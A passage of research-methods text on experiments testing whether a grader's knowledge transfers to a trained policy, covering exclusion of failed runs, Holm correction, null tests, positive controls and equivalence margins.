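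The developer also needs to decide in advance how to handle runs that fail completely. Yue and Vance left out runs in which the policy answered "I don't know" to at least 95% of the test questions, and reported how many there were. Leaving them out can favour a grader that causes more failures. For one policy and dataset, four of the six runs with the answer key failed, compared with none of the 18 runs with the policy's own vote. The developer should report the results both with and without the failed runs.

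Multiple comparisons need a correction, as they did for the six versions of each AMPLE-MATH solution. The Holm correction requires the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. The developer can partly avoid these stricter thresholds by naming the difference between F and E as the main comparison before training starts.

Three checks from *A Calibrated Instrument* would also help. In a null test, the developer compares two sets of runs that used the same grader and should find no difference. A positive control confirms that the test can detect transfer by using a grader whose knowledge is sure to reach the policy, for example through critiques that state the planted facts. For the third check, the developer decides beforehand what size of transfer gain would be too small to matter. If that limit is 2 points, a 95% interval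 from −1 to 1.5 points is good evidence that any transfer gain was too small to matter, while an interval from −3 to 5 is inconclusive.
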